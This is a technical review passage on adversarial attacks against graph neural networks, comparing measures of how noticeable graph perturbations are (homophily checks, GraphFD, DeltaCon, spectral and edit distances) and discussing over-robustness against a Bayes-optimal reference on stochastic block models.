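The attacks still did a lot of damage. With a budget of 10%, they cut the accuracy of one model, Graphormer, from 98% to 38% on celebrity news. Foth and colleagues suggest that the features that help the models recognise fake news differ in a way that this measure cannot capture. They also expected the result, because they never optimised the features of the injected users. However, they checked only for lower homophily, so the increase would not count as noticeable under their check, although it might under the original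 definition.

More recent papers, such as *Devil's Hand* (2025), also use the check. *Devil's Hand* attacks methods that learn from a graph while protecting each user's private data. It compares the distributions of similarity between each node and its neighbours, and between the two ends of each edge, before and after the attack. Neither distribution changes significantly, and the paper concludes that the attack is highly resistant to defences based on homophily. This claim is narrower than saying that the attack is hard to detect in general.

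*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) reports that the HAO penalty brings the homophily distribution closer to the original, but works less well on discrete features, such as whether a word is present, than on continuous ones. It suggests that this is because HAO relies on gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, and discrete features can't change by small amounts.

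*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) studies backdoor attacks, in which an attacker attaches a small group of nodes, called a trigger, to a target node to make a model give the answer the attacker wants. Some attackers make each trigger node similar to the target it attaches to. This narrows the homophily gap but may not close it, because a trigger node's neighbours also include other trigger nodes, which it would have to match too.

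### Comparing injected nodes with ordinary ones

A distribution over the whole graph can hide a few very strange nodes. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (Tao, Cao et al., 2022) instead compares the injected nodes directly with the ordinary ones, using three measures that are all lower for better-disguised nodes.

The closest attribute distance (CAD) is the distance from an injected node's features to those of the most similar original node. Smoothness is the average distance from a node's features to those of its neighbours, so a lower value means the neighbours are more similar. CAD ignores edges, so an injected paper whose features closely matched a real paper's would have a low CAD even if it cited papers on unrelated topics. Smoothness would detect those citations, but not a node that resembled its neighbours and had far too many of them.

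The third measure, Graph Fréchet Distance (GraphFD), takes both features and structure into account. A GNN converts each node and its surroundings within two steps into a list of numbers. GraphFD then compares the averages $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of these lists for the original nodes ($r$) and the injected ones ($m$):

$$\mathrm{GraphFD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_m\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_m-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_m)^{1/2}\right).$$

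This formula gives the distance between two multidimensional normal distributions. Tao and colleagues found that the lists for the original nodes followed such a distribution and assumed the same for well-disguised injected nodes. Two groups with the same averages and covariances would have a GraphFD of 0 even if their distributions differed in other ways.

They also ran five standard anomaly detectors, which look for unusual nodes without being trained on examples of attacks. On a graph of Amazon products, the detectors found an average of 98% of the nodes injected by G-NIA, an attack that causes a model to misclassify about 99% of its targets when nobody filters the graph. Adding the homophily penalty reduced the detection rate only to 91%.

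Tao and colleagues' own method, CANA, trains the attack to mislead a model that classifies nodes as injected or ordinary. The table shows all three measures on the product graph. The last column gives the range of misclassification rates after each of the five detectors had removed the nodes it flagged.

| Attack | CAD | Smoothness | GraphFD | Targets misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.0 | – | 25–26% |
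| PGD | 3.2 | 3.7 | 316 | 36–38% |
| PGD with HAO | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1,712 | 31–33% |
| PGD with CANA | 2.3 | 2.8 | 124 | 41–45% |
| TDGIA | 3.5 | 4.3 | 791 | 37–46% |
| TDGIA with HAO | 10.9 | 12.1 | 7,391 | 25–31% |
| TDGIA with CANA | 1.5 | 2.5 | 62 | 46–49% |
| G-NIA | 23.4 | 24.4 | 26,750 | 21–25% |
| G-NIA with HAO | 9.6 | 10.5 | 5,067 | 24–32% |
| G-NIA with CANA | 1.5 | 2.1 | 100 | 55–57% |

With TDGIA, the penalty for dissimilar neighbours nearly tripled the distance between neighbours, possibly because HAO uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of the feature vectors, while smoothness also depends on their length. If a node has the features (1, 2) and its injected neighbour has (10, 20), their cosine similarity is 1, but they are about 20 units apart. An anomaly detector could easily pick out the larger values.

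An attack can become less noticeable by two measures and more noticeable by a third. Adding HAO to PGD lowered both CAD and smoothness, but GraphFD rose to more than five times its previous value and the attack did worse after filtering.

Which disguise works better also depends on the defence. On a smaller Reddit graph, PGD with HAO made GNNGuard misclassify 52% of the targets, and PGD with CANA made it misclassify 35%. After filtering by the five detectors, the rates were 12–14% with HAO and 38–46% with CANA. HAO rewards the similarity that GNNGuard measures, whereas CANA imitates a node's whole surroundings.

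Tao and colleagues found that GraphFD rises with the detection rate, which supports using it as a general measure. But the detectors also received numerical summaries of each node's surroundings as input, so some agreement was likely. A detector that used other information, such as when each account was created, might rank the attacks differently.

GraphFD also doesn't account for the number of injected nodes. On the product graph, the attacks added 2,099 nodes to the original 10,494. Anyone who counted the nodes before and after would notice the increase, even if each new node looked ordinary.

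## Graph distances that give edges different weights

Statistical tests reduce each graph to a list of degrees, clustering coefficients or similarities and compare the lists. A researcher can also measure the distance between the clean and attacked graphs directly, with a formula that gives some edges more weight than others. This distance could replace the edge count in the attacker's problem.

In their survey, revised in 2022, Sun and colleagues allow $Q$ in the general condition $Q(\hat G, G)<\delta$ to be any distance, including the plain edge count. They also mention common neighbours, cosine similarity and Jaccard similarity, but note that few researchers have studied such distances in depth for attacks and that there is "no clear discussion" of how to set the limit $\delta$.

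They offer three principles for future work. In a static graph, both the number of changed edges and the change in the features should be small. In a graph that changes over time, the limit on perturbations should reflect how much the graph normally changes. The distance should also suit the task, since common neighbours can measure the similarity of two nodes but not of two separate graphs.

These principles leave most of the choice open. The first brings back the edge count without setting a limit, and the third rules out only obvious mismatches. The second is more useful because a defender could calculate the limit from past data, but would still need a distance to measure the changes. Some of the suggested distances also treat all edges alike. The Jaccard similarity of two edge sets is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the six-node graph of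 two joined triangles, it is 6/7 whichever edge the attacker removes.

### DeltaCon

Koutra, Vogelstein and Faloutsos (2013), in *DELTACON*, proposed a distance between two graphs with the same nodes, such as a company's email traffic on two different days. It compares how strongly each node influences every other node in the two graphs. The influences for one graph form the matrix

$$S=\left[I+\epsilon^2D-\epsilon A\right]^{-1},$$

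where $I$ is the identity matrix, $D$ holds the degrees along its diagonal, and $\epsilon$ is 1 divided by one more than the highest degree. Without the small term $\epsilon^2D$, this is roughly $I+\epsilon A+\epsilon^2A^2+\dots$, and the entries of $A^k$ count the routes of $k$ steps between two nodes. Two nodes therefore influence each other strongly if many short routes connect them. The distance between the graphs is

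$$d(G,\hat G)=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\sqrt{s_{ij}}-\sqrt{\hat s_{ij}}\right)^2},$$

and DeltaCon converts it to a similarity of $1/(1+d)$, which is 1 for identical graphs.

In the six-node graph, with $\epsilon$ fixed at 1/4, the influence between nodes 1 and 2 is 0.29. Removing the edge 1–2 lowers it only to 0.05, because both nodes are still connected to node 3. Most other influences barely change, and the distance from the original graph is 0.45. Removing the bridge 3–4 instead reduces the influence between any two nodes in different triangles to 0. The distance is 1.10, although each change removes only one edge.

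Koutra and colleagues set out three axioms for a similarity measure and four more properties it should have. The table compares these axioms and properties with the $l_0$ count, converted to a similarity in the same way.

| | Requirement | Does the $l_0$ count meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | Identical graphs have a similarity of 1 | Yes |
| Axiom | The order of the two graphs does not matter | Yes |
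| Axiom | The similarity of a complete graph and an empty one approaches 0 as the number of nodes grows | Yes |
| Property | A change that splits the graph matters more than one that keeps it connected | No |
| Property | In a weighted graph, removing a heavier edge matters more | Not applicable to 0/1 matrices |
| Property | Removing an edge matters more in a sparse graph than in a dense one with as many nodes | No |
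| Property | Targeted changes matter more than the same number of random ones | No |

An attack rate counts a removal for more in a sparse graph, because it divides by the number of edges, but it gives every edge in the same graph equal weight. Koutra and colleagues used four sets of small graphs to compare removing a bridge with removing an edge inside a dense group. Two measures based on counting gave both changes the same score every time. DeltaCon always rated the removal of the bridge as the larger change. None of the six other measures they tested had all four properties.

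To test the last property, they removed between 10% and 80% of the edges from four real networks. DeltaCon gave lower similarities when they removed all the edges of randomly chosen nodes than when they removed the same number of edges at random. "Targeted" here means concentrated on particular nodes, not meant to mislead a classifier. Even the smallest change, 10% of the edges, was larger than most attacks.

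The exact calculation compares every pair of nodes, which takes too long for a large graph. Koutra and colleagues therefore divided the nodes into random groups and calculated how much each group as a whole influences each node. This took about 160 seconds for a graph with 1.6 million nodes and 67 million edges. The shortcut never gives a lower similarity than the exact calculation, so a changed graph could meet a minimum similarity under the shortcut but fall below it under the exact calculation.

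They also showed how to base a limit on normal variation, as Sun and colleagues later recommended for graphs that change over time. Using emails from the energy company Enron, they compared each day's graph with the next day's and flagged days when the similarity was more than three standard deviations below the median. The flagged days coincided with major events in the company's collapse in 2001. A defender with daily copies of a network could do the same, but an attacker who spread the changes over many days might stay within the limit.

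A limited literature search found no attack paper that uses DeltaCon, either to restrict an attack or to check it afterwards. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) lists Nettack's degree test and a score for how likely an edge is to exist as measures of imperceptibility. Later papers have mostly compared statistics. *Disttack* (2024) uses the distribution of homophily, while *Model Stealing Attack against Graph Classification with Authenticity, Uncertainty and Diversity* (2023) uses six structural statistics, including the numbers of triangles and cliques. DeltaCon may be missing partly because of its computing time. Nettack can check a flip against the degree distribution by updating two totals, but a single flip can change the influence between many pairs of nodes, which is what DeltaCon compares.

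There is some evidence that DeltaCon would rate real attacks as larger than an edge count suggests. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared attackers' edges with original ones on ten structural measures. The attackers' edges had much higher betweenness, meaning that more of the shortest routes between other nodes pass through them. An edge that creates short routes between distant parts of a graph changes many of the node-to-node influences that DeltaCon compares.

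### Eigenvalues and rewiring

Other distances compare the eigenvalues of a matrix that represents the graph. A common choice is the Laplacian, $L=D-A$. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every node. If the eigenvector has length 1, its eigenvalue is the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the numbers at the edge's two ends. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest, called the algebraic connectivity, is 0 if the graph is in separate pieces and higher if the graph is hard to split.

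Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, used these eigenvalues to argue for a less noticeable kind of attack. Their method, ReWatt, attacks models that classify whole graphs. Each step removes an edge between nodes $a$ and $b$ and connects $a$ to a node $c$ that was two steps away from it. This keeps the number of edges the same. For small changes, the effect on an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ with eigenvector $x_i$ is approximately

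$$\Delta\lambda_i\approx\big(x_i[a]-x_i[c]\big)^2-\big(x_i[a]-x_i[b]\big)^2.$$

The first term comes from the new edge and the second from the removed one, so the two partly cancel. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues change little from one node to its neighbours. Nodes $a$ and $c$ should therefore have similar values in these eigenvectors, and the new edge should have less effect than an edge to a distant node.

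This argument usually holds, but adding an edge between two nearby nodes can change an eigenvalue less than rewiring does. Jin and colleagues wrote in their 2020 survey that Ma and colleagues had proved that rewiring has a smaller effect, but the original paper says only that this is "likely".

Ma and colleagues also tested the idea on graphs of Reddit discussions. For each graph that ReWatt had attacked successfully, they made another copy with the same number of edge additions and deletions. The clean graphs had an average of 2.6 separate components, compared with 3.02 after rewiring and 5.2 after the additions and deletions. Rewiring split 20% of the graphs into more pieces, while the additions and deletions split 87%. Most eigenvalues also changed much less under rewiring.

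These results support the view that rewiring disturbs a graph less than adding and deleting edges does. However, Ma and colleagues do not explain how they chose the edges for the comparison, and an attacker who added and deleted edges carefully could avoid splitting the graph. The results also provide little evidence about algebraic connectivity, because it was already 0 in any clean graph with more than one component.

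The two-step rule reduced the attack's success rate relatively little. When ReWatt could rewire up to 3% of the edges, it changed the predicted class of 38.7% of the graphs in the larger Reddit dataset, compared with 42.8% without the rule. Ma and colleagues left out molecules because rewiring can produce a chemically invalid structure. A chemist might spot such a change at once, even if the eigenvalues had hardly changed.

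Distances based on eigenvalues also do not always give bridges more weight. One common spectral distance sorts the eigenvalues of each graph and takes the square root of the summed squared differences. The Laplacian eigenvalues of the six-node graph are 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Removing the bridge changes them to 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, a distance of 1.62. Removing the edge 1–2, which is inside a triangle, changes one of the 3s to a 1, a distance of 2, so it is the larger change by this measure. Koutra and colleagues found similar failures with all three spectral distances they tried. They also pointed out that different graphs can have the same eigenvalues, so the distance between them is 0.

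### Edit distance

Suppose an attacker moves one end of the bridge in the six-node graph, replacing edge 3–4 with 3–5. This takes two flips, but the result is again two triangles joined by a bridge. The new graph is isomorphic to the old one, meaning that swapping the labels of nodes 4 and 5 turns one into the other.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, argue that a measure of robustness should treat isomorphic graphs as the same object. They start with three requirements for a new distance. Relabelling the nodes must not change it, it must never exceed the original distance, and it must otherwise be as large as possible. They prove that only one distance meets all three. For the $l_0$ count, it is

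$$\hat d(A,\hat A)=\min_P\left\|A-P\hat AP^\top\right\|_0,$$

where $P$ is any permutation of the nodes. This is the graph edit distance, the number of edges someone must add or remove to make the graphs isomorphic (or twice that number, for an undirected graph). Moving the bridge has an edit distance of 0.

If two nodes swap indices, a robust model should swap their predicted classes too. Many GNNs do this automatically because their calculations do not depend on node order. For such a model, a guarantee against any three edge flips also covers every reindexed version of the graphs those flips can produce.

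The basic edit distance gives every edge the same weight. Schuchardt and colleagues also extend existing guarantees to edit distances with user-set costs. If adding an edge cost 2 and deleting one cost 1, a budget of 4 would allow two additions or four deletions. This would suit a network where new connections are more noticeable than lost ones. But if costs depend only on the type of change, deleting a bridge costs the same as deleting an edge inside a triangle. The user also still has to justify the costs.

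*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tests an attack on models that generate graphs. It compares 100 clean graphs with their altered versions, using edit distance and a distance based on a normalised Laplacian. Both distances were low, and the paper concludes that the graphs are hard to tell apart. It reports no test of whether a person or a program could distinguish them.

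### Comparing resistances

*Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats* (Jin, Yu and Zhang, 2022) uses a distance that treats isomorphic graphs as identical and gives more weight to edges that are important for keeping the graph connected.

These graph distances start with the resistance distance between each pair of nodes, which treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor. In the six-node graph, the resistance between nodes 3 and 4 is 1 because the bridge is the only route between them, and removing the bridge makes it infinite. In a group of ten nodes that are all connected to each other, the resistance between any two is 0.2, and removing the edge between them raises it only to 0.25.

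The Gromov-Wasserstein distance then looks for the matching of nodes that makes the resistances in the two graphs agree as well as possible:

$$\mathrm{GW}(C,\hat C)=\min_P\sum_{i,j,p,q}\left(C_{ij}-\hat C_{pq}\right)^2P_{ip}P_{jq}.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ and $\hat C_{pq}$ are resistances in the clean and attacked graphs, and $P_{ip}$ is how much node $i$ in one graph matches node $p$ in the other. Finding the best matching is too hard in general, so Jin, Yu and Zhang use an orthogonal version that allows a different set of matrices $P$, for which they can calculate upper and lower bounds.

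A perturbation is small by this measure if the pattern of resistances stays nearly the same after the best matching. Moving the bridge in the six-node graph gives a distance of 0, while removing it gives an infinite distance. Removing the only edge of a paper with one citation also gives an infinite distance, even in a network of thousands. Jin, Yu and Zhang's attack therefore never disconnects the graph. They also found that the distance does not always grow as an attacker flips more edges, since a later flip can make the graph more like the original.

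Jin, Yu and Zhang kept the edge budgets and added the new distance as a further limit. On MUTAG, a dataset of 188 molecules, they allowed one edge flip per node and up to ten in total. For more than 80% of the graphs, they could either find a successful attack or prove that none existed within the limits. Loosening the distance limit left more graphs vulnerable and fewer with a guarantee. The distance can therefore support guarantees, but they did not test whether chemists or detection programs would miss the changes. Their limits also don't require the altered graph to be a possible molecule.

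The molecules have 17.5 atoms on average. The time to calculate the resistances grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so a single calculation on PubMed would take roughly a billion times as long as one on a molecule of that size.

### How the distances disagree

The table compares the distances on the six-node graph. It gives the edit distance in flips, DeltaCon with $\epsilon$ fixed at 1/4, and the eigenvalue distance computed from the Laplacian.

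| Change | Edge flips | Edit distance | DeltaCon distance | Eigenvalue distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Remove 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| Add 1–6 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| Replace 3–4 with 3–5 | 2 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Replace 1–2 and 5–6 with 1–5 and 2–6 | 4 | 4 | 0.95 | 1.23 |

The four-edge swap is the largest change by edge count and edit distance, the lost bridge is the largest by DeltaCon, and the lost triangle edge is the largest by eigenvalues. DeltaCon's ranking makes sense for someone who cares about how information spreads through a network, but the swap destroys both triangles, so a moderator looking for broken-up groups of friends would probably notice it first.

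A more basic difference is that DeltaCon counts moving the bridge as a change, because it assumes that nodes keep their identities, while the edit distance lets nodes exchange places and does not count the move. Ignoring the move is reasonable for a molecule, whose atoms have no names. In a citation network, though, paper 3 now cites paper 5 instead of paper 4, and anyone who compared its reference lists would see the difference. Including the features in the edit distance would help, because exchanging two papers with different words would then add to the distance.

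### Weighting edges by their effect on the model

All these distances weight edges by their role in the graph. In *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification*, Osselin, Kenlay and Dong (2023) point out that some pairs of nodes also matter more than others to a classifier's output. A guarantee that treats every pair alike can therefore be too pessimistic.

Noise, as Fang and colleagues call their estimate of a new edge's strength, does take the model into account. For a fixed target $u$, they rank the candidates $v$ by

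$$\widetilde{\mathrm{LN}}(u,v)=\frac{-\sum_c h_{u,c}\log h_{v,c}}{\sqrt{d_v+2}},$$

where $h_{u,c}$ is the probability that a surrogate GCN assigns to class $c$ for node $u$, and $d_v$ is the degree of $v$. The numerator is high when the model classifies the two nodes differently.

Suppose there are two classes, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the target. A candidate of degree 2 with these probabilities reversed has a noise of 1.04. If its degree were 14, its noise would be 0.52. A candidate of degree 2 with the same probabilities as the target has a noise of 0.16.

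Fang and colleagues built three attacks on this measure. NGA adds the edges with the most noise. NMA uses noise to make a shortlist and then repeatedly adds the edge that most reduces the model's confidence in the true class. NMAB also uses a shortlist but keeps several promising combinations of edges as it searches. The table gives the share of 1,000 targets per graph that each attack caused a GCN to misclassify, with a budget equal to the target's degree.

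| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 90.4% | 83.4% | 96.8% |
| NGA | 74.7% | 62.2% | 90.7% |
| NMA | 93.6% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| NMAB | 96.8% | 95.3% | 98.4% |

Noise is therefore a good way to find promising edges, but it does not fully predict the damage. NGA did worse than Nettack on all three graphs, partly because it calculates the noise on the clean graph and ignores how each added edge changes the effect of the next. But it was much faster, taking 0.01 seconds per target on PubMed, compared with 31 seconds for Nettack.

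The measure also depends on the model. Against GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, Nettack beat all three attacks on Cora and PubMed. The denominator in the noise formula comes from the fixed weights of a GCN, which may explain part of the difference.

The edges that NMA and NMAB chose mostly fit the theory. Almost none joined a target to a node of its own class, and the chosen nodes had few edges. On PubMed, where the average degree is 4.5, the nodes NMA chose had an average degree of 1.15.

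A defender might notice such edges because they join dissimilar nodes, but Fang and colleagues did not test this. They relied on the usual edge budget to keep the attacks unnoticeable. Limiting the total noise instead would not solve the problem, because it would restrict the attacker to edges that do little damage. A model could then appear robust only because the limit excluded the most harmful changes, including some that nobody would have noticed.

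## Keeping each node's true class the same

Distances and statistical tests measure how much a graph has changed. Researchers can also check whether the change has altered a node's true class. If it has, a model is not making a mistake by changing its prediction for that node.

This check needs a source for the right answer. In 2018, Dai and colleagues tested their attacks on a task where a simple program supplies it. They generated 15,000 random graphs, each with one, two or three separate pieces, and trained a GNN to predict the number of pieces. A program that visits every node can count the pieces without error, so they used it as their gold-standard classifier. In the six-node graph of two joined triangles, under the rule, an attacker may remove the edge 1–2, because the graph stays in one piece, but not the bridge 3–4, because that would change the right answer to two.

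The model still made many mistakes on graphs whose correct answer had not changed. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, an attack that learned by trial and error which edges to flip cut the model's accuracy from 93–98% to 49–61%, depending on how many steps away from each node the model used information.

Dai and colleagues had no gold-standard classifier for citation graphs, so they let the attacker delete only one edge from these graphs, within two steps of the target. An exhaustive search under this limit lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 70.7%. Allowing two changes would have lowered it to 60% or less, but they worried that deleting two edges might change a paper's true label, since most papers have few.

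### Adversarial and over-robust examples

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, made the right answer part of the definition of an attack. They worked mainly with images and suggested human vision as the reference. In *Revisiting Robustness*, Gosch and colleagues adapted the definition to nodes in a graph. Let $f$ be the model under attack and $g$ a reference classifier that stands in for the truth. The attacked graph $\hat G$ is adversarial for $f$ at node $v$ if

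$$f(G)_v=g(G)_v,\qquad g(\hat G)_v=g(G)_v,\qquad f(\hat G)_v\neq g(G)_v.$$

A change to a graph is adversarial if the model classified the node correctly on the clean graph and now predicts a different class, although the node's true class has stayed the same. Suppose a GNN correctly classifies a machine-learning paper with edges to four other machine-learning papers, and an attacker adds an edge between it and a genetics paper. If the reference classifier still assigns the first paper to machine learning but the GNN now assigns it to genetics, the change is adversarial.

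Gosch and colleagues also defined the opposite failure. The attacked graph is an over-robust example if

$$f(G)_v=g(G)_v,\qquad g(\hat G)_v\neq g(G)_v,\qquad f(\hat G)_v=g(G)_v.$$

If the attacker replaces all four neighbours with genetics papers, the reference classifier may switch to genetics. If it does, a GNN that still predicts machine learning is over-robust. The table shows the possible outcomes in the two-class case for a node that the model classified correctly before the attack.

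| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| True class stays the same | Robust | Adversarial example |
| True class changes | Over-robust example | Correct |

Under an ordinary edge budget, researchers count both outcomes on the left as robustness and both on the right as successful attacks. A model that assigns every paper to machine learning would look perfectly robust, because no attack can change its prediction. It has no adversarial examples under the new definition either, but it has an over-robust example wherever the true class changes.

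Researchers had already found this failure in image classifiers, where people can tell when the right answer has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and models trained to be robust still classified it as a 3. They also tested a model proven to keep its correct prediction on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered images by hand within that limit, the model's predictions matched the human labels only 12% of the time.

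### A graph model with a known best answer

Nobody can label thousands of altered citation graphs by eye, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a contextual stochastic block model. Each node gets one of two classes with equal probability, then 21 feature values drawn from a Gaussian distribution around its class's average. Each pair of nodes gets an edge with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not.

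In a graph of 1,000 nodes, this gives each node about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other. Gosch and colleagues chose the probabilities to match the averages in Cora. They varied $K$, the distance between the two classes' average features, measured in standard deviations. A node's features are almost useless for predicting its class when $K$ is 0.1 but nearly always sufficient when $K$ is 5.

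Because the researchers know every probability in this process, they can calculate how likely each class is for a given node. The Bayes classifier always picks the more likely class, and no other classifier can have a higher expected accuracy. Gosch and colleagues used this classifier as the reference. The model remains a common test bed for this reason, and *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) uses it to study how close GNNs can come to the best possible result.

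For classes A and B of equal size, the calculation comes down to a short sum. The logarithm of the odds in favour of A is

$$Kt+(n_A-n_B)\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}.$$

$n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of neighbours in each class, and $p$ and $q$ are the two edge probabilities. The value $t$ is the node's position on the line between the two average feature vectors, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint towards A. With these probabilities, the last logarithm is about 1.45, so each neighbour multiplies the odds by a little over 4.

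When $K=1$, a node of class A with typical features has a $t$ of 0.5, so its features contribute 0.5 to the sum, about a third as much as one edge. If it has three neighbours in A and one in B, the sum is $0.5+2\times1.45=3.4$, which corresponds to odds of about 30 to 1 for A. An attacker who adds an edge to a node of class B lowers the sum to 1.95. A second such edge lowers it to 0.5, and a third lowers it to −0.95, which makes B more likely than A.

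Deleting an edge to a neighbour in A would also lower the sum by 1.45. These two kinds of flip therefore change the most likely class fastest, and it does not matter which nodes of class B the attacker picks. If $K$ is 5, a typical node's features contribute 12.5, so the attacker would need more than eight such flips to outweigh the features alone.

### How few flips change the most likely class

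For each value of $K$, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs and added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time. They connected each test node to a set number of nodes from the other class, choosing those with the most similar features, and checked whether the Bayes classifier's prediction had changed. The table gives the percentage of test nodes the Bayes classifier got right before the attack and the percentage whose most likely class changed.

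| | K = 0.1 | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 50.8 | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Accuracy from features and edges | 89.7 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Class changed by 1 flip | 14.3 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Class changed by 2 flips | 35.9 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Class changed by 3 flips | 58.5 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
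| Class changed by as many flips as the node's degree | 75.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Class changed by degree plus two flips | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At $K=1$, an attacker with a budget of three flips could change the most likely class of nearly half the nodes. With a budget of the node's degree plus two, which Zügner and colleagues had used to test Nettack, the attacker could do so for almost all of them. Even one flip, the limit that Dai and colleagues considered safe, was enough for 9.1% of the nodes. Global budgets can be looser still, since they do not limit the flips at any one node.

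Gosch and colleagues describe these shares as lower bounds because they tried only one set of flips for each node and budget, and another set might have changed the class where theirs did not. The true shares are probably not much higher, though, because adding edges to the other class is already the fastest way to change the most likely class in this model.

The table gives the share of nodes whose class can be altered by at least one permitted change, not the share of permitted changes that alter a node's class. Most budgets allow changes that preserve the class, such as adding three neighbours from the node's own class, but existing attacks tend to make changes that alter it. Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack against a model that ignores edges, so the attack never succeeded and always used its full budget. At $K=1$, it changed the most likely class of 43.6% of the nodes with a budget of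 three flips, and of 90.1% with a budget of the node's degree plus two. Against an ordinary GNN, an attack may succeed after one or two flips, before the most likely class has changed.

### How much robustness is over-robustness

To find out how much a model's measured robustness exaggerates, Gosch and colleagues counted the flips it withstood at each node in two ways. The usual count $R(f)$ includes every flip up to the point where the prediction changes or the budget runs out. The stricter count $R(f,g)$ includes only flips that leave the most likely class the same. They divided each count by the node's degree, averaged over the test nodes and calculated

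$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

In the earlier example, the true class of the node with four neighbours changes at the third flip. With a budget of four flips, a model that never changes its prediction would score 4/4 by the usual count but 2/4 by the stricter one, so half of its apparent robustness at that node would be over-robustness.

For a GCN at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to each node's degree, the figure was 30.3%. It fell to 20.9% when the researchers added label propagation. After the GCN makes its predictions, label propagation repeatedly mixes each node's prediction with those of its neighbours, using the known classes for training nodes.

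This helps because a GCN predicts a node's class using its neighbours' features but not their classes. The attack connected the target to nodes of the other class that had similar features, so the new edges gave the GCN little information that would change its prediction. The Bayes classifier also used the known classes of those nodes, which partly explains the gap between the two. The GCN was also a poor classifier here even before the attack. At $K=0.5$, its accuracy on clean graphs was 71.5%, compared with 86.1% after label propagation and 90.3% for the Bayes classifier.

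The 30.3% comes from an attack that Gosch and colleagues designed to be weak in order to reveal over-robustness. Unlike the shares of changed classes, it is not a lower bound, because a stronger attack usually changes the prediction sooner and leaves fewer flips to count after the true class has changed. The table shows over-robustness at $K=0.5$ for five attacks with the same budget. The version of DICE in this experiment only adds edges. GR-BCD uses the gradients of the attacked model, so it does not need a surrogate.

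| Attack | GCN | GCN with label propagation | Label propagation alone | Model without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar nodes | 30.3% | 20.9% | 13.7% | 35.6% |
| DICE | 29.2% | 20.0% | 13.4% | 35.0% |
| SGA | 16.9% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 36.4% |
| Nettack | 11.4% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 26.4% |
| GR-BCD | 7.6% | 1.9% | – | – |

Edge attacks cannot change the predictions of the model without edges, so its column shows how over-robust a model would be if it met the usual goal of never changing its prediction within the budget. Over-robustness also falls as the features become more informative. For the GCN under the weak attack, it fell from 14.1% at $K=2$ to 0.4% at $K=5$. Results were similar on synthetic graphs with power-law degrees.

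When researchers only want to compare models, the choice between the usual count and the stricter one often has little effect. When Gosch and colleagues used Nettack or GR-BCD, the two counts ranked the models in nearly the same order, and only models that were already close changed places. With weak attacks such as DICE, the rankings could change completely. Label propagation on its own looked like the least robust method under DICE by a wide margin. Once the researchers corrected for changed classes, it was the most robust method for $K$ up to 0.5, because many of the changed predictions that had counted against it were correct.

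This supports using edge budgets in benchmarks, as long as the attacks are strong. But SGA is only slightly weaker than Nettack, and the correction still changed some of its rankings, so it may be hard to tell in advance whether an attack is strong enough.

### What happened on Cora-ML

Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness on real graphs, but they looked for signs of it. On Cora-ML, they took papers that a GCN had classified correctly and connected each one to papers from a single other class, starting with those most similar to it according to the GCN. They counted how many edges they could add, up to 128, before the prediction changed.

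Half of the Cora-ML papers with only one original edge kept their predicted class after more than 10 edges were added. In the block model, when edges mattered to the classification, a node's most likely class changed on average after no more edge flips than the node had edges. It also took more flips to change the GCN's predictions on Cora-ML than on block-model graphs with $K=1.5$, where about a fifth of its robustness was already over-robustness.

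Label propagation alone usually changed its prediction after fewer than half as many flips as the GCN, although its accuracy was only slightly lower (84.0% compared with 87.1%). Adding label propagation to the GCN removed many of the most extreme cases and left accuracy almost the same, at 86.7%. With only 20 labelled training papers per class, a more common setting, the GCN's predictions took even more flips to change. On PubMed, most of them seemed to stay the same after all 128.

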